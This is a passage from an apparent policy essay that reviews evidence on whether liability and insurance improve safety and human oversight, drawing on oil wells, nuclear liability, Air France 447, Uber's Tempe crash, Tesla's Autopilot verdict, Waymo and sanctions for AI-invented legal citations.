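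Large companies can also sell their old wells to poorer companies. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue wells are transferred especially often and tend to go to companies with lower revenue. The University of Michigan's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* reports that transferred wells are 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells with no recent transfer. Transferred wells go on to produce about as much as the others, which counts against the explanation that buyers choose wells with more life left in them. Since 2024, California has required financial cover for the full clean-up cost when a company transfers a low-producing well. The think tank Carbon Tracker found that such transfers then fell substantially.

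A ruling that shielded parent companies had the opposite effect on safety. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's hazardous waste. FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains that the parent is liable if it manages or directs operations specifically related to pollution, or if a court has grounds to pierce the corporate veil. Taking an active part in the subsidiary's general business does not make it liable.

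Some appeals courts had previously held parent companies liable more readily than others, so the ruling changed the law in only part of the country. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared subsidiaries in the regions where parents gained protection with subsidiaries elsewhere. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent where parents gained protection. Subsidiaries there invested less in reducing pollution but did not produce more. In a 2019 discussion of the paper, the economist Oren Sussman put the fall in production-related measures to reduce pollution at 15 to 17 percent.

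This comparison assumes that emissions in the two groups of regions would otherwise have followed the same path. The appeals courts had not taken their earlier positions at random, and a regional change in industry or enforcement around 1998 could have produced a similar gap. But Akey and Appel found that the increase came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries. That supports the liability explanation, because a parent's liability matters most when its subsidiary cannot cover the damages itself.

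*Bestfoods* also made it risky for a parent company to supervise its subsidiary, because a parent that directs the subsidiary's waste disposal may have to pay for the clean-up. Leaving those decisions to local managers is safer. Akey and Appel measured pollution, not how closely parents supervised their subsidiaries. But if courts applied the same test to AI, a wealthy company might keep its engineers away from an agent that its subsidiary ran, even if those engineers were best able to correct it.

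Companies may also respond to liability by moving dangerous work into smaller firms. Hazards such as workplace carcinogens can cause disease many years after exposure, and a small company may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, compared industries with different levels of these hazards and linked tougher liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial growth in the number of small corporations in risky sectors.

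Their evidence is weaker than the Texas evidence because hazardous and safe industries differ in many ways besides liability. Small firms can also have ordinary commercial reasons to enter a market after liability rises, even if they intend to pay for any harm they cause. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin compared states with different toxic waste laws and concluded that strict liability had not necessarily increased the number of small firms. They did find fewer and less severe pollution releases under strict liability, after accounting for the possibility that states adopt strict rules because they already have a pollution problem. Boomhower's dissertation adds that this benefit did not extend to the smallest firms.

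### Insurance for fuel tanks and for drivers

Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks that can leak into water supplies. Many American states run funds that pay for the clean-up. When Michigan ended its fund, tank owners had to turn to private insurers. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, followed individual sites over 14 years and compared Michigan with Illinois, which kept its fund. It estimated that the switch to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* puts the reduction at more than 3,000 leaks over eight years, with an average clean-up cost of $125,000.

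Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. A state fund that charges every owner the same fee gives no such reason, and neither does the flat premium in the earlier chemical storage example.

Only Michigan made the change, so anything else that affected its tanks in those years could distort the estimate. Owners who fear a higher premium also have less reason to report small leaks, so recorded leaks could fall more than actual leaks.

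*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) explains why insurance might prevent tank leaks better than fines or safety rules. A small station can declare bankruptcy instead of paying a large fine after a leak, and it can ignore a safety rule if inspectors seldom visit. An insurer collects its premium before anything leaks and risks its own money if it fails to check the tank.

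Car insurance appears to have made drivers less careful. Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities* (2003) compared the 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1970 and 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory or adopted no-fault rules. Under a no-fault rule, a driver's own insurer pays for certain injuries whoever caused the crash, and the injured person is less able to sue. The study found that wider insurance cover led to more traffic deaths. Its abstract gives the increase caused by no-fault laws as about 6 percent, while NBER's summary, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives about 10 percent.

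States choose their own insurance laws, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A state might adopt compulsory insurance because its roads are becoming more dangerous, or change its speed limits or policing in the same years. Cohen and Dehejia used instrumental variables, a statistical method, to isolate changes in insurance cover that did not result from such influences. The method fails if the laws affected deaths other than through insurance cover. A later study, *On the Road Again*, also found higher death rates in states that raised the minimum amount of cover between 1982 and 2006. This association is open to the same objection, because states chose those minimums too.

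The two results are compatible because insurance replaced different arrangements. In Michigan, someone else already paid for tank owners' leaks, and the new insurers began charging the owners for the risk. Many uninsured drivers had faced at least some of the cost of a crash themselves, and insurance removed that cost.

The insurers also differed in what they could observe. A tank's age and type are easy to record and stay the same from day to day. A car insurer can raise a driver's premium after a crash, but during the period of the study it could not see whether the driver was tired or looking at the road. An AI agent's permissions are more like a tank's age and type, while its supervisor's attention is more like a driver's. If that comparison holds, insurance will do more to encourage technical limits on AI than to keep human supervisors alert.

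The studies of oil wells, factories and fuel tanks are about safety in general. Companies plugged wells, installed equipment and replaced tanks, but none of the studies measured whether people had more time or authority to catch mistakes. The traffic study is closer to human oversight, because drivers have to watch for danger and react in time. But it counts deaths, which also depend on how far people drive and how safe their cars are.

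### Police officers and the cities that pay for them

An employee who supervises an AI system may be personally liable for a mistake and still expect the employer to pay. American police officers are in the same position. The Supreme Court has long assumed that officers must pay damages themselves, and it uses that assumption to partly justify restricting lawsuits against them. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), the law professor Joanna Schwartz surveyed police agencies and governments to find out who had actually paid.

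Her study covered 44 of the largest law enforcement agencies and 37 smaller ones. Governments paid 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered, according to SCOTUSblog. The Week's *Police don't pay damages in civil rights cases* reports that officers in the large agencies contributed $171,300 of the $735 million paid in 9,225 cases between 2006 and 2011. That averages less than $19 a case. New York officers made most of these contributions, in 34 cases. Their median payment was $2,125, according to Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014).

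Schwartz's figures show who paid, but without a comparison group they cannot show how officers would behave if they paid more. Officers also have other reasons to avoid misconduct, including the risk of dismissal or prosecution. But the study does show that people who are personally liable in law can pay almost nothing in practice, and an AI supervisor whose employer indemnifies them could be equally well protected.

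The cost might still improve supervision if it reached the police department. *How Governments Pay* (Schwartz, 2016) examined which public budgets the money comes from. According to a review in Jotwell, it found that a department that pays for lawsuits out of its own budget may receive extra money from the city to do so, in which case the department bears no loss. Schwartz suggests that outside insurers may be better placed than self-insured cities to put pressure on the police.

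Insurers put pressure on police departments. The law professor John Rappaport interviewed people in the insurance industry. In the University of Chicago Law School's *John Rappaport on "How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police"*, he describes insurers that influence departments' policies, train their officers and audit their work. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2016), he warns that policies weaken the incentive to prevent claims if they have no deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays). Law360's *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?* reports that the insurance rates of Madison, Wisconsin, rose by 42 percent between 2015 and 2018, while the city paid $13 million over three police shootings. Maywood, California, lost its insurance and closed its police department.

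These accounts show what insurers ask for, but not whether officers behave better as a result. Rappaport said there was too little data to tell whether the insurers' work reduced claims, and LPE Project's *Insurance Risk and Democratic Police Reform* notes that legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz question the evidence for this kind of private regulation. In *Is Police Behavior Getting Worse?*, Ouss and Rappaport examined 23 years of claims against about 350 agencies with the same insurer and found that claims had declined over the last decade while lawsuits and payouts rose. Because every agency used that insurer, the decline cannot show what the insurer contributed.

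In *Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight*, Clark (2026) studied Vallejo, California, which changed its liability cover. The city had belonged to a group of public bodies that shared their losses. The group charged members mainly according to payroll, so a city with a violent police department paid the same rate as one with a careful one. After expensive claims against Vallejo's police, the group raised the amount the city had to pay on each claim from $500,000 to $2.5 million. Vallejo left in July 2018 and bought cover elsewhere. Its yearly contribution more than doubled, from $391,857 to $852,775, and it appointed a risk manager.

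Clark used records from 893 other Californian agencies to predict how many violent crimes Vallejo's police would have solved without the change. From about the eighth month, they solved roughly 30 more a month than predicted. They had previously solved an average of 34 a month. When Clark repeated the calculation for 248 agencies that had not changed their insurance, only one showed a larger effect.

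The estimate depends heavily on the model's prediction of what would have happened without the change, which nobody can observe. On Clark's chart, recorded solved crimes appear to stay below 60 a month, while the estimated gain reaches 44, so the model must have predicted a fall to fewer than 16 a month. Vallejo had also done worse than predicted in the year before the change. Clark argues that this makes the estimate conservative, but a department at a low point may recover for other reasons. The city changed its insurer, deductible and management at once, so the study cannot separate their effects.

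Solving crimes is also a measure of police output, not of misconduct or supervision. Clark's most direct evidence on supervision is much weaker. Between 2018 and 2019, outside complaints against Vallejo officers fell from 34 to 11, while investigations the department opened itself rose from 6 to 12. Closer supervision might produce this pattern, but the numbers are small and come from one city over two years.

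### Nuclear power as a model for AI catastrophes

Insuring nuclear power is the closest parallel to insuring against an AI catastrophe, because the worst accidents are rare and could cost more than any operator owns. International conventions dating from the 1960s make a reactor's operator liable regardless of fault and bar victims from suing its suppliers. The operator must hold insurance or another financial guarantee, and countries may cap its liability.

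The United States reaches a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator's coverage pays for the public's losses even if a supplier was at fault. Each power plant site has $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides what further help to provide.

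*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Cristian Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers alone would be liable, regardless of fault and up to a limit, for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one, and they would have to insure against these events. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on prevention and lobby for stricter regulation.

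The arrangement would stop a developer and a deployer from defeating a victim's claim by blaming each other. Compulsory insurance would also make a developer with few assets pay something for the risk it creates. Under the American system of shared payments, an accident at one nuclear plant can cost every other owner money, which gives owners a further reason to care about one another's safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. A small group of AI developers that shared losses might set up a similar body, although each would owe far more than a nuclear plant owner, since five companies would have to contribute $3.2 billion each to raise $16 billion.

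The main economic objection is to the cap. If an AI system caused $1 trillion of harm, a $16 billion limit would leave more than 98 percent of the loss with victims and taxpayers. A cap therefore weakens a developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters, just as having too few assets to pay would. Supporters can answer that removing the cap would not give the developer the money to cover the rest. Japan places no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant had to hold only ¥120 billion of cover. The 2011 accident there led to more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, and the state had to provide the finance.

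AI is also harder to inspect than a reactor. A reactor stays in one place under one operator, and engineers can trace how its pumps and valves might fail. Thousands of companies may adapt the same AI model, and some developers publish models that anyone can copy. Insurers would have trouble telling whose changes caused a disaster or estimating its probability beforehand.

A nuclear operator runs the control room itself, so the law places liability on the company that employs the supervisors. For many AI systems, that company is the deployer. Making only the developer liable could weaken supervision by deployers for the same reason the developer's indemnity could in the storage example, because the company that employs the human operators would no longer pay for a leak.

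The nuclear record cannot show how much liability improved safety. American power reactors have operated under the Price-Anderson Act since the industry's early years, so there is no comparable group of reactors without it. The government has also regulated their design and operation throughout. Regulation accounts for much of the human supervision too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the people who run a reactor and sets the minimum number on each shift, so an owner cannot replace them all with a cheaper automatic system. But during the Three Mile Island accident, licensed operators misread what was happening inside the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water that the automatic system was supplying.

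## Accident records: pilots, safety drivers and car owners

The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling water because their instrument readings were misleading. A relief valve had jammed open and water was draining from the reactor, but no instrument directly showed how much was left. The operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full.

Elish (2019) uses this accident to explain her theory in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen whether or not anyone intends it. Less than two weeks after the meltdown, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. A presidential commission later recommended paying more attention to how people use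 control rooms, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, when reporters can see what the operator did but not yet what the designers did. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine. A software error made it deliver massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered nothing. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose. By then inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer.

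Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea of moral crumple zones. Such cases can establish that these zones exist and help explain how they form, but they cannot show how common the zones are. Accident records leave out the times when a supervisor caught the error and nothing happened, and Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall. The advantage of accident records is their detail, since investigators can often work out, second by second, what the supervisor could have known and done.

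### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilot of an A330 moves a stick that sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. Normally the computers override any command that would make the aircraft stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. If the computers lose reliable data, they switch to a mode without this protection, called alternate law.

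*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructs the last four and a half minutes of the flight. The captain was resting and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the computers switched to alternate law. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Lowering the nose would have ended the stall, but he mostly kept pulling it up. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

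The copilots knew part of what had happened. Within 11 seconds, the copilot who was not flying said they had lost the speed readings and named the change to alternate law. He asked his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged these corrections imprecise but sufficient to manage the situation in the short term.

However, the crew got no message that the computers had detected conflicting airspeeds. The cockpit did not display the angle at which the wings met the air, and the stall warning was a sound with no visual signal. Guidance bars on the screens disappeared and came back, and may have led the crew to think they were doing the right thing. Elish adds that neither pilot could feel the other's movements through the stick, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

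The stall warning became misleading. When the pilot wrongly raised the nose and the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. They had the authority to save the aircraft and, at first, enough time, but they lacked some of the information and skill that meaningful oversight requires. The BEA concluded that the warning's design and airline pilots' training did not reliably produce the response the safety system depended on. It also found that other crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure for lost airspeed, so the problem was not limited to these two pilots.

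Elish's description of a human with little control fits the copilots only loosely. She calls the stall a relatively simple problem that they should have had the knowledge and time to fix. The better complaint is that Airbus and Air France had more control over the copilots' preparation than the copilots did.

American news coverage nevertheless focused on the pilots, according to Elish. She cites a CNN story that described their loss of "cognitive control" and did not mention the known trouble with the probes until its second half. NHPR, however, put the sensors before pilot error in its 2012 headline, *Air France 447 Crashed Due To Faulty Sensors, Pilot Error*.

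Aviation rules also tend to place blame on the pilot. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish argues that the rules for certifying autopilots have a similar effect, because they treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot is not at fault under these rules. The Air France pilots were dead and could not be punished, but both companies used their mistakes as a defence in court.

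### The Paris ruling and the €225,000 fines

That defence worked for years. Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019. Another court revived it in 2021, but the trial court acquitted both companies in 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) explains that the trial court found the companies had been imprudent but found no indisputable causal link to the crash.

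On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. DW reported that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". It fined each company €225,000, the maximum, and ordered them to pay the costs of the case (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

The faults are listed in the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026). The court found that Airbus:

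- had not added a cockpit message that explained the fault within the first seconds, although earlier incidents had involved all three probes
- had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident
- had classified the loss of airspeed as "major" when it should have been "hazardous", which would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded
- had been slow to warn airlines about the danger.

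Air France had not adequately trained its pilots for this situation and had made too little use of its crews' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

The court concluded that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and it rejected the argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash. The BEA counted the pilots' control inputs among the causes, but in the court's view the companies had helped to create the situation in which the pilots made those mistakes.

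All these faults affected the pilots' ability to supervise the aircraft. They concerned the information the pilots got in the cockpit, what they had practised, and what the companies knew but had not passed on. Punishing such faults in court gives companies a reason to make oversight meaningful. France's main pilots' union, SNPL, had joined the proceedings and welcomed the ruling as recognition that the crash was more than an isolated human error (*Crash du vol AF447*, 2026).

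The ruling may be overturned. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews questions of law. The company said the judgment contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and prosecutors' submissions before both decisions. Air France also said it would appeal. At least one of the faults is also open to dispute on technical grounds. After the crash, test pilots from the European aviation regulator simulated the blocked probes and confirmed the "major" classification.

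A fine of €225,000, or €987 for each person killed, can deter very little. If an airline thought it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a crash each year, the expected fine would be €225 a year, far less than the cost of extra pilot training. The companies had much more to lose from compensation claims, years of legal fees and damage to their reputations.

A larger fine might not have helped either. Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes Pascal Weil, who represented Air France, as saying that the airline could have provided high-altitude training but "sincerely believed it was unnecessary". If it did believe that, a larger fine would not have made the training seem worth paying for, though the threat of one might have led the airline to study its crews' incident reports more closely.

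The conviction also came too late to explain the improvements in safety. Air France and Airbus had already decided to replace the probes by the time of the crash, and the first aircraft had received new ones two days earlier. Air France replaced the rest by 11 June 2009. That summer it gave pilots an extra simulator session on unreliable airspeed, including flight at high altitude, and in September Airbus recommended similar training to airlines. Fear of claims may have hastened this work, but so may the regulator's orders and the wish to avoid another crash.

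### Uber's test car in Tempe

The Air France copilots had to take over from a mature system that rarely failed. Rafaela Vasquez supervised an experimental one. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk, and Vasquez was the only person in the car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives this sequence:

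| Seconds before impact | Self-driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looks down |
| 1.2 | Recognises the danger and begins a one-second pause before any braking | Looks down |
| 1 | Pause continues | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looks at the road |
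| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Begins to steer |

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers often met jaywalkers. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent violent braking at false alarms. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

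Uber relied on the safety driver to act in an emergency, but the system gave no alert when the emergency began. The alert came a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for anyone to react, so Vasquez could have prevented the crash only by noticing Herzberg without help.

Nothing blocked Vasquez's view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. But a television show was streaming on Vasquez's phone. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone.

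Uber had made such a lapse more likely. Until the autumn of 2017, it had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet so it could run more cars. A camera filmed each driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. Uber's self-driving division also had no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of its tests.

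The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. The NTSB's task is to prevent accidents, not to assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

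Only the driver faced criminal charges. According to Elish, the Tempe police chief told a reporter within days of the crash that Uber was unlikely to be at fault and that the driver could face charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

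Vasquez took the public blame, as Elish's theory predicts, but she could have prevented the death by doing what Uber had trained her to do. Her treatment was unfair in comparison with Uber's, because the company's decisions about staffing and checks affected every car in its fleet and led to no criminal charge.

Uber's conduct before the crash counts against the safeguard argument. As a large company, it could expect to pay for harm caused by its own employees and software, yet it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It may have believed that the tablet made the second person unnecessary, but if so, liability did not lead it to test that belief carefully enough.

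After the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads, and eight days later Arizona suspended its permission to test in the state. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in the car, monitored the drivers' attention in real time and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to account for jaywalkers. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

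The death clearly led to more human supervision as well as better software, but liability was only one of several pressures on Uber, which also faced the suspension, a federal investigation and intense publicity. The prosecution of Vasquez cannot have caused the changes, because it began almost two years after testing resumed.

### The Tesla crash in Key Largo

Vasquez was an employee, so Uber could not reduce its civil liability to Herzberg's family by blaming her. Tesla can use this defense because its drivers are customers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which can steer the car and control its speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and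 severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the plaintiffs' two main arguments about the car's design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and that its system for keeping them attentive was inadequate. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people about what the system could do.

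The jury therefore blamed the human more than the machine, as participants did in the blame experiments, but held the manufacturer responsible for making supervision easy to neglect. The faults that the Paris court identified similarly concerned the conditions of oversight.

According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation. These awards total $42.6 million and represent only Tesla's 33 percent share. The full compensation was therefore about $129 million, of which McGee's share was about $86.5 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the amount Tesla owes to $242.6 million.

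Blaming McGee saved Tesla about $86.5 million in compensation, leaving it to pay a third of the total harm the jury had found. Punitive damages raised what the company owed to nearly twice that total.

The final sum is uncertain. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had argued that McGee deserved all the blame, that the car was not defective, and that carmakers do not insure everyone against reckless drivers. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* reports that the company has indicated it will appeal. Tesla also says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If that limit applies to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $170 million. Before the trial, Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement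 offer.

This case was also unusual because the victims were not the Tesla's driver. According to Marquette Law School, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would receive nothing, because the law bars claims by people who bear most of the blame. If McGee had hit a wall and died, Tesla could have owed no damages for the same defect. The company's legal incentive to keep drivers attentive therefore comes largely from the minority of crashes that hurt somebody else.

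Tesla changed its marketing, but the immediate cause was a regulatory case. In December 2025 a California judge ruled that its use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading. Electrek reports that in February 2026 Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its California sales only by agreeing to drop the name. Tesla has also stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. The verdict may have added to the pressure, since the plaintiffs had also complained that the name was misleading.

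The best-known change to driver monitoring came before the 2025 verdict, so the verdict cannot explain it, although earlier lawsuits may have contributed. In December 2023, after an investigation by the federal road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. In 2024 the regulator opened a further inquiry into whether the update was enough.

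The verdict's effect on Tesla's legal strategy is easier to see. The company has settled at least four more Autopilot cases since losing the trial. A settlement compensates the victims, but it doesn't change the monitoring system in other drivers' cars unless its terms require that.

### Driverless taxis

Elish recounts that Google's self-driving car project decided to do without a driver after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which a car does nearly all the driving but a person must take over when something goes wrong. The project later became Waymo, which runs taxis with nobody at the wheel.

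Waymo is both developer and deployer, since it develops the driving system and operates the taxi service. Its taxis have no safety driver or owner at the wheel who could take some or all of the blame for an injury. Some legislatures have also given immunity to people who use automated vehicles, which directs claims towards companies.

Waymo can still blame other road users. Between 2015 and 2017, Google published accident records for its test cars that attributed nearly all the collisions to human drivers. Elish noticed that many were rear-end crashes, and suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected. If so, those drivers took the blame for a misunderstanding that Google's software had contributed to.

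Waymo's safety record suggests that a car can be safe without a supervisor on board. In 2025 the company's researchers estimated that, over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The distance was too short to compare deaths reliably, since there is roughly one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. The figures also don't show that liability made the cars safe, because Waymo would need permits from regulators and the trust of its passengers even if nobody could sue it.

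Waymo still uses remote workers. When one of its cars can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked street, it can send them a request for help. A worker views the car's camera feeds and answers a question or suggests a route, while the software continues to drive.

A remote worker can meaningfully oversee a slow problem, because the car can wait while the worker makes sense of the scene, and the worker's answer can change what the car does next. Remote workers offer little protection against sudden danger. Uber's system recognised the danger to Herzberg 1.2 seconds before the impact, and a remote worker alerted then could hardly have looked at the screen before the car hit her. A driverless taxi company can therefore accept full liability, employ people who exercise real judgement, and still depend entirely on software to avoid a sudden collision.

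## Professionals who sign off on AI output

Many people who check AI output have more time than a remote worker overseeing a driverless taxi, who cannot stop a sudden crash. A lawyer can spend an afternoon on a brief before filing it, and an insurer's doctor can open a patient's file before refusing to pay a claim. The law also makes checking part of their job, and courts or licensing bodies can punish them personally if they skip it. If personal liability leads people to supervise AI properly, it should do so in these professions.

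### Sanctions for invented citations

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. AI tools sometimes invent a decision, make up a quotation from a real one, or cite a real one for a claim it does not support. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a ruling that this duty includes reading the cases cited and reviewing subordinates' work before filing. White & Case (2026), a law firm, notes that the American Bar Association applies the same duty to AI output.

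The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In June 2023 Judge Castel of the federal court in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 penalty over a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. He found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had consciously avoided learning the truth and had misled the court. He attached one of the fake decisions to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases lawyers use to check citations, loaded the text of the fake case and added links to it, then removed it within days.

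The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database held 2,203 by October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

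In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counted 11 American cases from 2023, 37 from 2024, 524 from 2025 and 668 from 2026 up to 27 July. Most involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026.

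The usual penalty is small. Only 158 of the database's 587 entries record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median payment is $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees. The largest payment, $110,204, came from an Oregon case in which two lawyers submitted 23 fabricated citations and eight invented quotations, according to Fortune (2026). The database also records professional discipline in 116 entries.

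Courts also differ widely in how they discipline lawyers. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to be careful, despite what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of wrong and invented citations.

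A $3,000 penalty may not give lawyers much reason to check AI output. Suppose that verifying a brief takes two hours, which the lawyer could otherwise bill at $300 each. A lawyer who worried only about the penalty would give up that $600 only if skipping the check carried more than a 20 percent chance of having to pay. But a sanction can also count against a lawyer in later cases. AEI describes how a federal court in Wyoming sanctioned the lawyer Michael Morgan in 2025 over eight non-existent cases. When he later asked to appear in a different case, the judge there held the sanction against him and said he had not shown that he had learned from it.

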